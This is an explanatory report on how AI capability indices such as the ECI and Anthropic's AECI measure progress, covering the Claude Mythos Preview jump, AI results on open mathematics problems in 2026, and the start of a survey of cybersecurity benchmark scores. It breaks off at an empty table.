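score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)))

*C<sub>m</sub>* is the ability of model *m*, and *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, meaning the ability at which a model should score 50%. The slope *α<sub>b</sub>* sets how steeply the score rises with ability at that point.

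The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The fit had 253 adjustable numbers, with about five scores for each.

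The equation works with any zero point and unit, because its predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every ability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. The paper therefore sets the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or 13 ECI points.

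### How old and new models get onto one scale

Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link the tests they did take. In this example, the easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 88.1% | 11.9% | 2 |
| C | 95.3% | 26.9% | 3 |
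| D (newest) | – | 88.1% | 6 |

B's and C's scores on the easy test give their abilities. From these abilities and their scores on the hard test, we can calculate that test's difficulty (4) and slope (1), which puts D's ability at 6. D would have scored 99.8% on the easy test, only 4.5 percentage points more than C. On the common scale, D's ability is three logits above C's, or 15 months of progress at the earlier examples' rate of 0.2 logits a month.

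Saturated tests also lose most of their influence. In a least-squares fit, a score's influence on the ability estimate depends on the square of the curve's steepness at that score. If two tests have equal slopes and a model scores 95% on one and 50% on the other, the first has about 1/28 of the influence of the second. In the last section's index of twenty tests, fifteen were saturated. If models score about 50% on the other five, those five have a quarter of the weight in a plain average but about 90% of the influence in this kind of fit.

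The links between tests can be weak, though. Suppose C had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95.3%, a difference of about seven questions in 400. The hard test would then appear to have a shallower slope, and D's lead over C would grow from 3 logits to 4.4. If C had scored 93%, the lead would shrink to 1.8. Real fits are steadier because many models link the tests. But a model that has taken both an old test and a much harder new one will often be near the ceiling of the first and the floor of the second, where its scores give the least information about its ability.

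The long-run trend is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. Across 100 refits of the model, each with a random set of benchmarks dropped, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The newest model's score is less certain because it is based on fewer results, and fewer tests are difficult enough to match that model's ability.

### Where the ceiling returns

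The ECI has no maximum, but it is estimated from tests that do, so it becomes less precise as models approach full marks. For a 400-item test with a slope of 1, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 0.10 logits if the model scores 50%, 0.23 at 95%, and 0.50 at 99%. If ability rises by 0.2 logits a month, 0.50 logits is two and a half months of progress. A model with full marks on every test would have an infinite estimate, as with METR's time horizons, if the fit did not penalise large values.

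The shape of the curve also matters more near the top. The team tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as the S-curve. But the two imply very different gains on nearly saturated tests. A rise from 95% to 99% is a gain of 1.65 logits on the S-curve, but only 0.16 on a straight line as steep as the middle of the S-curve. The data don't show which is right, so the estimated size of a jump that appears only on easy tests is unreliable.

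Faulty items cause a further problem, because the basic equation assumes that scores on every test can range from 0% to 100%. A model that solved every sound problem in the first three tiers of the old FrontierMath would have scored 57%. The equation would give that model an *α*(*C* − *D*) of only about 0.3, as if it had solved just over half of the sound problems.

The difficulty of very hard tests is uncertain for the opposite reason. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve near zero, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the fit probably overestimates their difficulty. When a strong model finally does well on one, refitting can change the test's estimated difficulty and the estimated abilities of models that nobody has retested.

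### One ability for every skill

A latent scale does little to reveal a jump in one narrow area. Suppose a model scores 50% on each of twenty equally difficult tests, and its successor scores 95.3% on one of them and 50% on the rest. The successor gains three logits on that test, but the single ability estimate that best fits all twenty scores rises by only 0.09 logits. If three logits represents fifteen months of progress, the index shows less than half a month.

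If only a few models have taken a test and the newest one does very well on it, the fit may also account for part of the surprising score by lowering the estimate of the test's difficulty instead of raising the estimate of the model's ability.

A field's weight in the index depends partly on how many benchmarks exist for it. The paper notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. The paper's own collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Models' estimated ability was also 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers publicize than on others, which is equivalent to over two months of progress, but the difference could be chance.

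A single ability predicts most scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. A jump in one field would appear in the variation it doesn't explain, so an analyst can look for one in the residuals, the gaps between predicted and actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, while several Claude models scored below theirs on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The paper cites an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second pattern in the scores after general ability. Burnham called this combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics "Claudiness".

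### Detecting a faster trend

The team also tested whether the index could reveal a lasting acceleration. They simulated models whose ability suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, generated benchmark scores, and fitted the index to those scores alone. They then fitted two straight lines to the best models' estimated abilities, let the program choose the breakpoint, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. They counted a ratio above a set threshold as a detection.

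When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress after two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

In simulations without any acceleration, the method raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, if one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught all of them, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. These results justify using the method only to flag cases for investigation, as the paper recommends, and not to settle them.

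Even the delay of two to three months looks optimistic. The simulated scores came from the same equation that the index fits, so every simulated model had a single ability. The simulations also had a steady supply of harder benchmarks. They therefore didn't test what happens when a gain is confined to one field or when the best model already scores near the maximum on most of the tests.

On real data, the method put a breakpoint around April 2024. Progress was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95. The team had set a threshold of 2 for a detection, so this near-doubling didn't count as one. At about the same time, the doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from seven months to four.

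### What sped up in 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* revisited the question using four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics index, and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months.

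On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up. Overall, two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upwards continuously fit nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to determine the current growth rate or establish that there was a sharp break.

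The cause is uncertain too, because Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of several changes that happened within a few months. Developers began training models to reason, used more reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts), and spent more computing power on each answer. The three measures also consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. They also overlap, since the mathematics index and the ECI share several tests.

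WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress on a chart of record scores, but Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions after preparing the data in four ways, including one that fills in daily values between releases.

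A single straight line fitted from 2023 onwards understates the pace of improvement since 2024, so an ordinary new model will appear above the line and could be mistaken for a jump.

### Anthropic's index and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the same method to its own models in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks published on April 7. Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly unpublished. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal results, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

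To find out whether AI was speeding up its own research, Anthropic kept only models that set a new high on the AECI and used each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn as a breakpoint. For each breakpoint, it fitted a line to the points on each side and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
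|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 2.0 |

Anthropic then removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio depended on them. It also refitted the index at each past release, using only data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. It concluded that the trajectory had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied greatly with the data and method.

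Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. Most were below Mythos Preview's level, and too few were at its level to estimate its score precisely. The internal collection of hundreds of tests therefore had the same shortage of hard items as a single saturated benchmark.

Anthropic uses the index mainly to rule out the possibility that AI is speeding up progress in general capabilities, since AI can't be doing so if that progress hasn't sped up. This argument is reasonable for a broad acceleration but weaker for a large gain in one kind of research skill, which could barely move a general index. Anthropic attributed the bend in the index to advances by human researchers and kept the details of those advances confidential.

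### Three sizes for the same jump

The same jump comes out as about five, six or more than eight months, depending on the calculation.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which is 5.1 months of progress at that rate. On the chart in the earlier card, the score rises by about eight points, from roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 to 161 for Mythos Preview. That is 6.1 months of progress at the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year. The steepest slope in that card, 67.4 points a year, would produce 11.3 points in the two months between the two models, or 8.6 months of progress at the earlier rate.

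Much of the disagreement comes from the figures measuring different things. The 5.1 months is how far the model was *ahead* of the trend, while the other two figures count all the progress since Opus 4.6, including the expected two months' worth. The table makes the three figures comparable, assuming for the first row that Opus 4.6 was exactly on trend.

| Calculation | Months of prior progress | Months ahead of trend |
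|---|---|---|
| Distance above the fitted line | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Gain read off the chart | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Slope after Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

The slope figure is the least trustworthy. A gain of eight points in two months is 48 points a year, not 67.4, so either the fitted line starts below Opus 4.6's own score, or the chart reading or the dates are wrong. With Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint, the later line is also fitted to only one new model.

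The two cards' trends differ partly because Anthropic mixed up two models that were both called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, points out that Anthropic at first set the newer one at 130 instead of the original. Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake spread 20 points over a smaller gap in ability, which made every slope steeper. The abilities in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply an increase of about 24%, more than enough to raise a slope of 13.6 to 15.7. A gain converted to months of progress is unaffected as long as the gain and the trend come from the same chart.

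The margin of error is larger than any of these differences. Anthropic's later intervals for similar models extend three to four points below the estimate and four to seven points above it. If Mythos Preview's interval was similar, a central estimate of five months ahead could reflect a true lead of about two months to nine or more. An index built only from cybersecurity tests gives a different estimate of the jump's size.

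The consultant's post also used the AECI to estimate Mythos Preview's time horizon, which METR's tasks were too short to measure. For earlier models, the logarithm of the time horizon followed the AECI very closely, and extending this relationship gave Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. At four months per doubling, going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 takes seven months, which again puts the model five months ahead. The estimate starts from the AECI score, so this agreement is not independent evidence, but it shows that a five-month lead is also plausible when measured by time horizon.

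### A step or a faster pace

One model above the trend line cannot show whether progress has sped up permanently. Suppose a model is *A* months ahead of a trend that continues as before, and the breakpoint is *T* months before the model. The model has made *T* + *A* months of progress in *T* months, so the slope ratio is about 1 + *A*/*T*. For a step of 5.1 months, the ratio is about 3.6 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 (two months earlier), 2.2 at Opus 4.5 (about four months) and 1.8 at Sonnet 4.5 (about six months). Anthropic's ratios of 4.28, 1.86 and 2.0 are fairly close to these. Most of their spread therefore reflects how recent the breakpoint was, and a single step with no lasting acceleration could have produced all three.

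The next model, Opus 4.7, came nine days later. According to its system card, it was only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. On Epoch AI's public index, it did slightly worse than the trend. *Claude Opus 4.7* gives it 157, one point above Opus 4.6, when ten weeks of ordinary progress would have added between two and three. Because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, the slope ratio excluded it. Excluding it is defensible for tracking the best model available, but it means the ratio can't fall when a developer's other models return to the old trend.

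Opus 4.8 followed in May and was also on the old trend. Anthropic (2026) reported that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 advanced the frontier only modestly in June, and Anthropic found it about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the line. Anthropic put Opus 5 at 162.1 and Mythos 5 at 161.3, which are too close to tell the models apart.

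By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 could compare several models from one fit:

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 46 |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview raised the whole trend line once, after which progress continued at the old pace. The scores fit that conclusion. Mythos 5.1 gained 2.5 points over Mythos 5 in about three months, slightly less than the old trend would add. At 67.4 points a year, the AECI would have risen by about 27 points between April and September, and it clearly did not.

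A smaller lasting acceleration is harder to rule out. Doubling the old pace would have added only about three more points between June and September, and the intervals are nine to eleven points wide. Refitting the index can also change the score of an unchanged model. Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 in the July fit to 159.5 in the September fit, a drop equal to more than a month and a half of progress. Anthropic considers such shifts normal and well within its margins of error, but they are large compared with the gains between successive releases.

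## Abilities no test covered: mathematics in 2026

An index of AI capability gives zero weight to any ability its tests don't require, so the index stays the same however much that ability improves. For example, proving the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics, would not raise a model's score on any of the nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

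Tests for a new ability often come late. A benchmark that every model fails costs money and can't rank the models, so designers tend to wait until models show some promise. Epoch AI released its first set of unsolved mathematics problems in early 2026. Its announcement, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, acknowledges that AI systems had already solved several minor open problems by then.

Price indices have a similar weakness. Statisticians measure inflation by following the prices of the same goods over time. When a new good replaces an old one, they often add it at its current price and track only later changes. In the 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus showed how this distorts the price of light. Light became far cheaper as people moved from candles to oil and gas lamps and then to electric bulbs, but much of the saving came from the switches themselves, which the indices didn't record.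 Nordhaus measured the cost of a fixed amount of light and found that conventional indices had overstated the growth in its price since 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand. If a benchmark joins an AI index after models have gained the ability it tests, the index misses that gain unless someone also runs the older models on the benchmark.

### From contest medals to the Riemann hypothesis

Until 2026, most tests of AI's mathematical ability used problems that somebody had already solved. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). In Epoch AI's early 2026 interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that basically every frontier model had reached that standard, and he considered it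 a good baseline for what to expect of them.

FrontierMath is much harder. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had solved 87% of Tiers 1–3 and 88% of Tier 4, the hardest tier, which Epoch AI added in 2025. Even allowing for the faulty problems that held down the early scores, scores on Tiers 1–3 rose by at least about five logits in 19 months.

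| Date | Problems with known answers | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% on FrontierMath | – |
| Mid-2025 | Gold at the Olympiad | – |
| March 2026 | 50% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (old version) | First solution on FrontierMath: Open Problems |
| May 2026 | – | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture |
| June 2026 | 87% on Tiers 1–3, 88% on Tier 4 (corrected version) | – |
| July 2026 | – | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
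| August 2026 | – | Ten results from OpenAI's Astra |
| October 2026 | – | OpenAI's results on 372 problems |
| November 2026 | – | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

The problem solved in March was about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Dahlgren (2026) reports in *AI for mathematics* that researchers got solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

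The unit distance conjecture was far better known. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions, proposed it in 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. It also notes that the proof used a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

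On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

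One of the October results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin, narrowing region. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote of having thought such a result "complete science fiction".

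Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Alpöge describes guiding the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community has verified the proof. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with one of OpenAI's October results.

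### Counting the results

A count by djbinder shows how unusual the recent successes are. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then checked which of the top 100 had been solved and when. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. In AI Impacts' terms, those 32 amount to over 34 years of prior progress in half a year.

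The ranking doesn't depend on which problems AI companies chose to attempt, so the count is much more informative than a company's own list. The ranking measures fame more than difficulty, though. Problems that stayed open longer also had more time to collect mentions, so the top 100 may include too few that people solved decades ago, which would understate the earlier rate. But the bias would have to be enormous for the earlier rate to have been close to 32 solutions in six months.

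Only a minority of the results were counterexamples, which can be easier to find by searching. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems differently, by having language models compare pairs of them for importance. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release covered 90 of those 500. Both rankings show that some of the problems AI solved were not obscure.

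In mid-August, however, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found only weak evidence of the same acceleration. It checked five older lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped solve that year. One list, by the mathematician Ben Green, had 13 dated solutions in the seven years to 2025, or just under two a year. It had three more in 2026 by mid-August, counting one half-solved problem. At the old rate, the probability of three or more solutions in that period was about 11%. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI released its 372 results. Short lists of famous problems are therefore a poor way to detect acceleration early, because solutions are normally so rare that even several in a year can be due to chance.

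### Testing models on unsolved problems

Adamczewski and Bloom recount that the mathematician Terence Tao objected in a 2026 lecture that AI companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts or how much computing the successes took. It is also often unclear how much mathematicians guided the model and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems, so the announcements can't show when models first became able to solve them.

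Epoch AI built two benchmarks of open problems that address much of this. One of them, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has 50 problems that mathematicians have seriously tried to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the collection a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. An editorial board sorts the problems into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough".

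Epoch AI includes a problem only if a program can check a proposed answer. For example, one problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. A computer can quickly check a candidate, but nobody knows how to find one that works. Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the drawbacks of this design. Many important problems call for a general proof and so don't qualify. Between about 10% and 40% of the problems may have no solution of the required kind, so it's uncertain how many can be solved. Epoch AI also retires each problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the answer. It therefore reports no percentage scores, and the benchmark can't show how far one model is ahead of another. By August 2026, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems,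 mostly less interesting ones, according to a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI.

FrontierMath Erdős, the test introduced earlier, does give percentages. Its problems come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's questions. Counting solutions on the site would be misleading. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved on Bloom's list, but people had solved some of them years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The problems also vary widely in difficulty. Bloom therefore picked 68 of the 652 that were still open for the test, choosing only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

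A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so the benchmark can include questions that call for a general proof. Models get one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They can use mathematical software and a library of papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet. Once the solution to a problem becomes public, Epoch AI can drop that problem and compare newer models on the rest.

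Requiring Lean makes the grading reliable but the task harder. A model may find a correct argument and then reach its spending limit while translating it. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the 18-page AI proof on unit distances took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep result that the original could cite.

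In the first tests, published on September 1, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. If all five were equally capable, a single model would get both solutions a fifth of the time, so the scores alone don't show that Astra was better. Repeated runs are more convincing, because Astra solved both problems in all ten of its attempts at them. With larger budgets and different set-ups, it also solved three others at least once.

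Claude Fable 5 scored zero on the 68 problems, but Alpöge had used it in July to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. A test near its floor can therefore miss a model's ability to help make an occasional major discovery elsewhere.

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 (25%) of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's October release. This share is not comparable with Astra's 3%, because it includes every solution by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts.

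### Did the older scores give warning?

Results on FrontierMath showed that AI was improving quickly at mathematics. When Epoch AI announced the open-problem benchmark in early 2026, it correctly concluded from this progress that AI systems would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. Another warning came from First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In its second round, held before September, at least one AI system earned a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems.

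Forecasters still expected the biggest results to come much later. In July, a month after Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. A week before the announcement, they predicted 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't update their predictions regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

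Misreading the scores doesn't fully explain this, because nobody knew what FrontierMath score a model would need before it could solve open problems. When Epoch AI tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the 14 open problems in its pilot, the models could generally solve easier variants with known solutions. They showed little promise on the open problems themselves, and sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped trying. Those attempts gave little reason to expect the first solution within weeks.

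FrontierMath scores also had little room left to rise. GPT-5.4 Pro in March and Fable 5 in June were both near the highest reachable score on the version used to test them, just as AI was starting to solve important open problems. The scores therefore gave good advance warning of the direction of progress but very little of its timing.

### Is discovery a separate ability?

Perhaps problems with known answers can't measure discovery. The failures in Epoch AI's pilot fit this view, since the models understood the subject but couldn't produce anything new. FrontierMath accepts a correct final answer without a proof, whereas most research consists of finding and proving general statements.

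The third round of First Proof provides evidence that general benchmarks missed a wider gap in research mathematics between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI had measured a gap of about four months on general benchmarks. In October, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems and had 30 experts grade the proofs. One system used Kimi K3, an open-weight model. All of its proofs contained major errors, and reviewers found Kimi K3 generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Kimi K3 came out in the summer, so it was about half a year or more behind in research mathematics at release. This comparison doesn't require a scale for measuring ability, but ten problems and one open-weight model are a small sample.

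First Proof also shows that a test can measure much of what research requires even when its problems have already been solved, as long as the problems come from real research, their solutions are unpublished, and experts grade the whole argument. All 10 First Proof problems have human solutions of at most 12 pages, and GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of them.

Difficulty may explain more than novelty does. FrontierMath's problems take a specialist hours or days. For the first problems in Epoch AI's newer benchmark of open problems, contributors guessed that the best-placed mathematician would need between one week and ten years of full-time work to have an even chance of solving them. Epoch AI warns that these guesses may be no better than noise, but the gap between the two benchmarks is very wide. A model could fail the open problems because they are longer and harder. If so, FrontierMath missed the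 later gains because its hardest problems were too easy.

The solutions suggest that discovery and ordinary problem-solving overlap. According to Epoch AI, even the most impressive AI results as of July 2026 had applied known techniques. Proofs and Prompts records that in October the mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. Such work requires a model to know a vast literature, find the right tools in it and apply them correctly over many pages. A model can improve at all of these gradually, without gaining a new kind of ability.

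Even if the models improved steadily, the number of solved problems may have jumped, because an almost-correct proof doesn't solve a problem. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in a similar way in 1919, once steadily improving aeroplanes could fly the whole distance. The 32 solutions are strong evidence of a jump in mathematics as a field, but they don't prove that the models improved faster than their earlier trend. Showing that would require the success rates of successive models on one set of open problems, which nobody had before September 2026.

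### How much does more computing explain?

Some of the change may come from using more computation on each problem. FrontierMath limits a model to a million tokens, including everything it reads and writes. OpenAI's largest effort used far more. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the company had used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

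In controlled tests, spending more solved more problems, but costs rose steeply. In First Proof's October round, GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved 7 of 10 problems for $36. A more elaborate system built on the same model solved 9 for $1,888, about 52 times as much. On the Erdős problems, the benchmark run produced two solutions for roughly $20,000. Across all its attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 and got solutions to five problems.

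OpenAI's entry solved two more problems in First Proof's October round than in the previous one, while its cost fell from $117 to $36. A larger budget therefore can't explain the improvement, but with only ten problems per round, luck or an easier set could.

Most of OpenAI's October results were also fairly cheap. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. However, OpenAI obtained the near-miss on the Riemann hypothesis outside its standard procedure.

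Counting failed attempts raises the computing time per result. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, or nearly 11 for every one on which it published a result. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which is still modest for an open research problem.

The Erdős problems allow a rough comparison between models at similar cost. GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts in the benchmark run cost $545–572 each, more than the intended $300, because Adamczewski and Bloom had to meter them before OpenAI published its prices. Epoch AI then retried 56 of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, two to five times each, again without success. By the end of October, 12 of the 63 had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's newer model. These typically cost no more than the failed Astra attempts, so the gain probably came from a better model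 rather than higher spending. The comparison isn't exact, since Astra had to write its proofs in Lean and the newer model didn't always have to.

Computing power helps explain why so many results appeared at once. At Astra's success rate of 2 in 68, a company that tried 4,000 problems of similar difficulty would solve about 118. OpenAI's 63% of full solutions comes to about 234, or 6% of the problems it tried. The two sets of problems differ, so the comparison doesn't show that ability doubled. But it suggests that much of the increase from a handful of solutions in September to hundreds in October came from the number of problems OpenAI tried. A sudden increase in the count is therefore much weaker evidence of a capability jump than an increase in the success rate on a fixed set of problems.

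### Results from unreleased models

Many of the most important results came from models that outsiders could not test at the time. OpenAI used an internal model for the unit distance problem in May and an unreleased version of Astra for the ten results on August 1. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz wrote at the time that nobody outside the company knew how big a jump Astra was over the best public models. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported a cost of under $2,000 per solution but not how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

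Epoch AI's first scores on the Erdős problems, from a pre-release version of Astra, came a month after that announcement. The October results came from another internal model, and Alpöge used internal Claude models for the Riemann hypothesis. Public models produced the March solution and the Jacobian counterexample, so outsiders had access to some of the new ability. But on October 6, even a perfect public benchmark of mathematical discovery would have had no score for the model that had just produced results on 372 open problems, because OpenAI was still working on its release.

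## Claude Mythos Preview: one jump measured in several ways

Outsiders could not test the models behind most of 2026's mathematical results, but several groups tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7. Because of the model's skill in cybersecurity, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. By mid-June, testers had published more than a dozen measurements of that skill. The model barely beat its rivals on some of them, but on others it did things no earlier model could do.

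Part of the confusion comes from mixing up finding vulnerabilities with writing exploits. Vulnerabilities are mistakes in software that an attacker could use, and exploits are programs that use a known vulnerability to take some control of the software. An attacker needs to do both, but a model can improve much more at one than at the other. Most of the tests measure exploit writing.

### Tests the model had outgrown

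Cybench consists of 40 challenges from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Anthropic ran 35 of them ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved every challenge every time. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative about frontier models.

CyberGym, the test in which models must trigger crashes from descriptions of known flaws, was a little less saturated. Mythos Preview scored 83% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67%. Epoch AI later used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6. Assuming a ceiling of 95%, the revision reduces the gain from 1.1 logits to 0.7, so more than a third of the apparent jump came from an outdated score for the older model.

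The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own capture-the-flag challenges, which have four levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview was close to its rivals on the easier levels. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on the expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI described the challenge results as "continued improvement".

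Public tests may have been saturated well before April. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, considered them "totally saturated" by late 2025. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so it has an interest in this view, but Anthropic's results fit it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, is the 32-step simulation mentioned earlier, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site. The table combines AISI's first results with those in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

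| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
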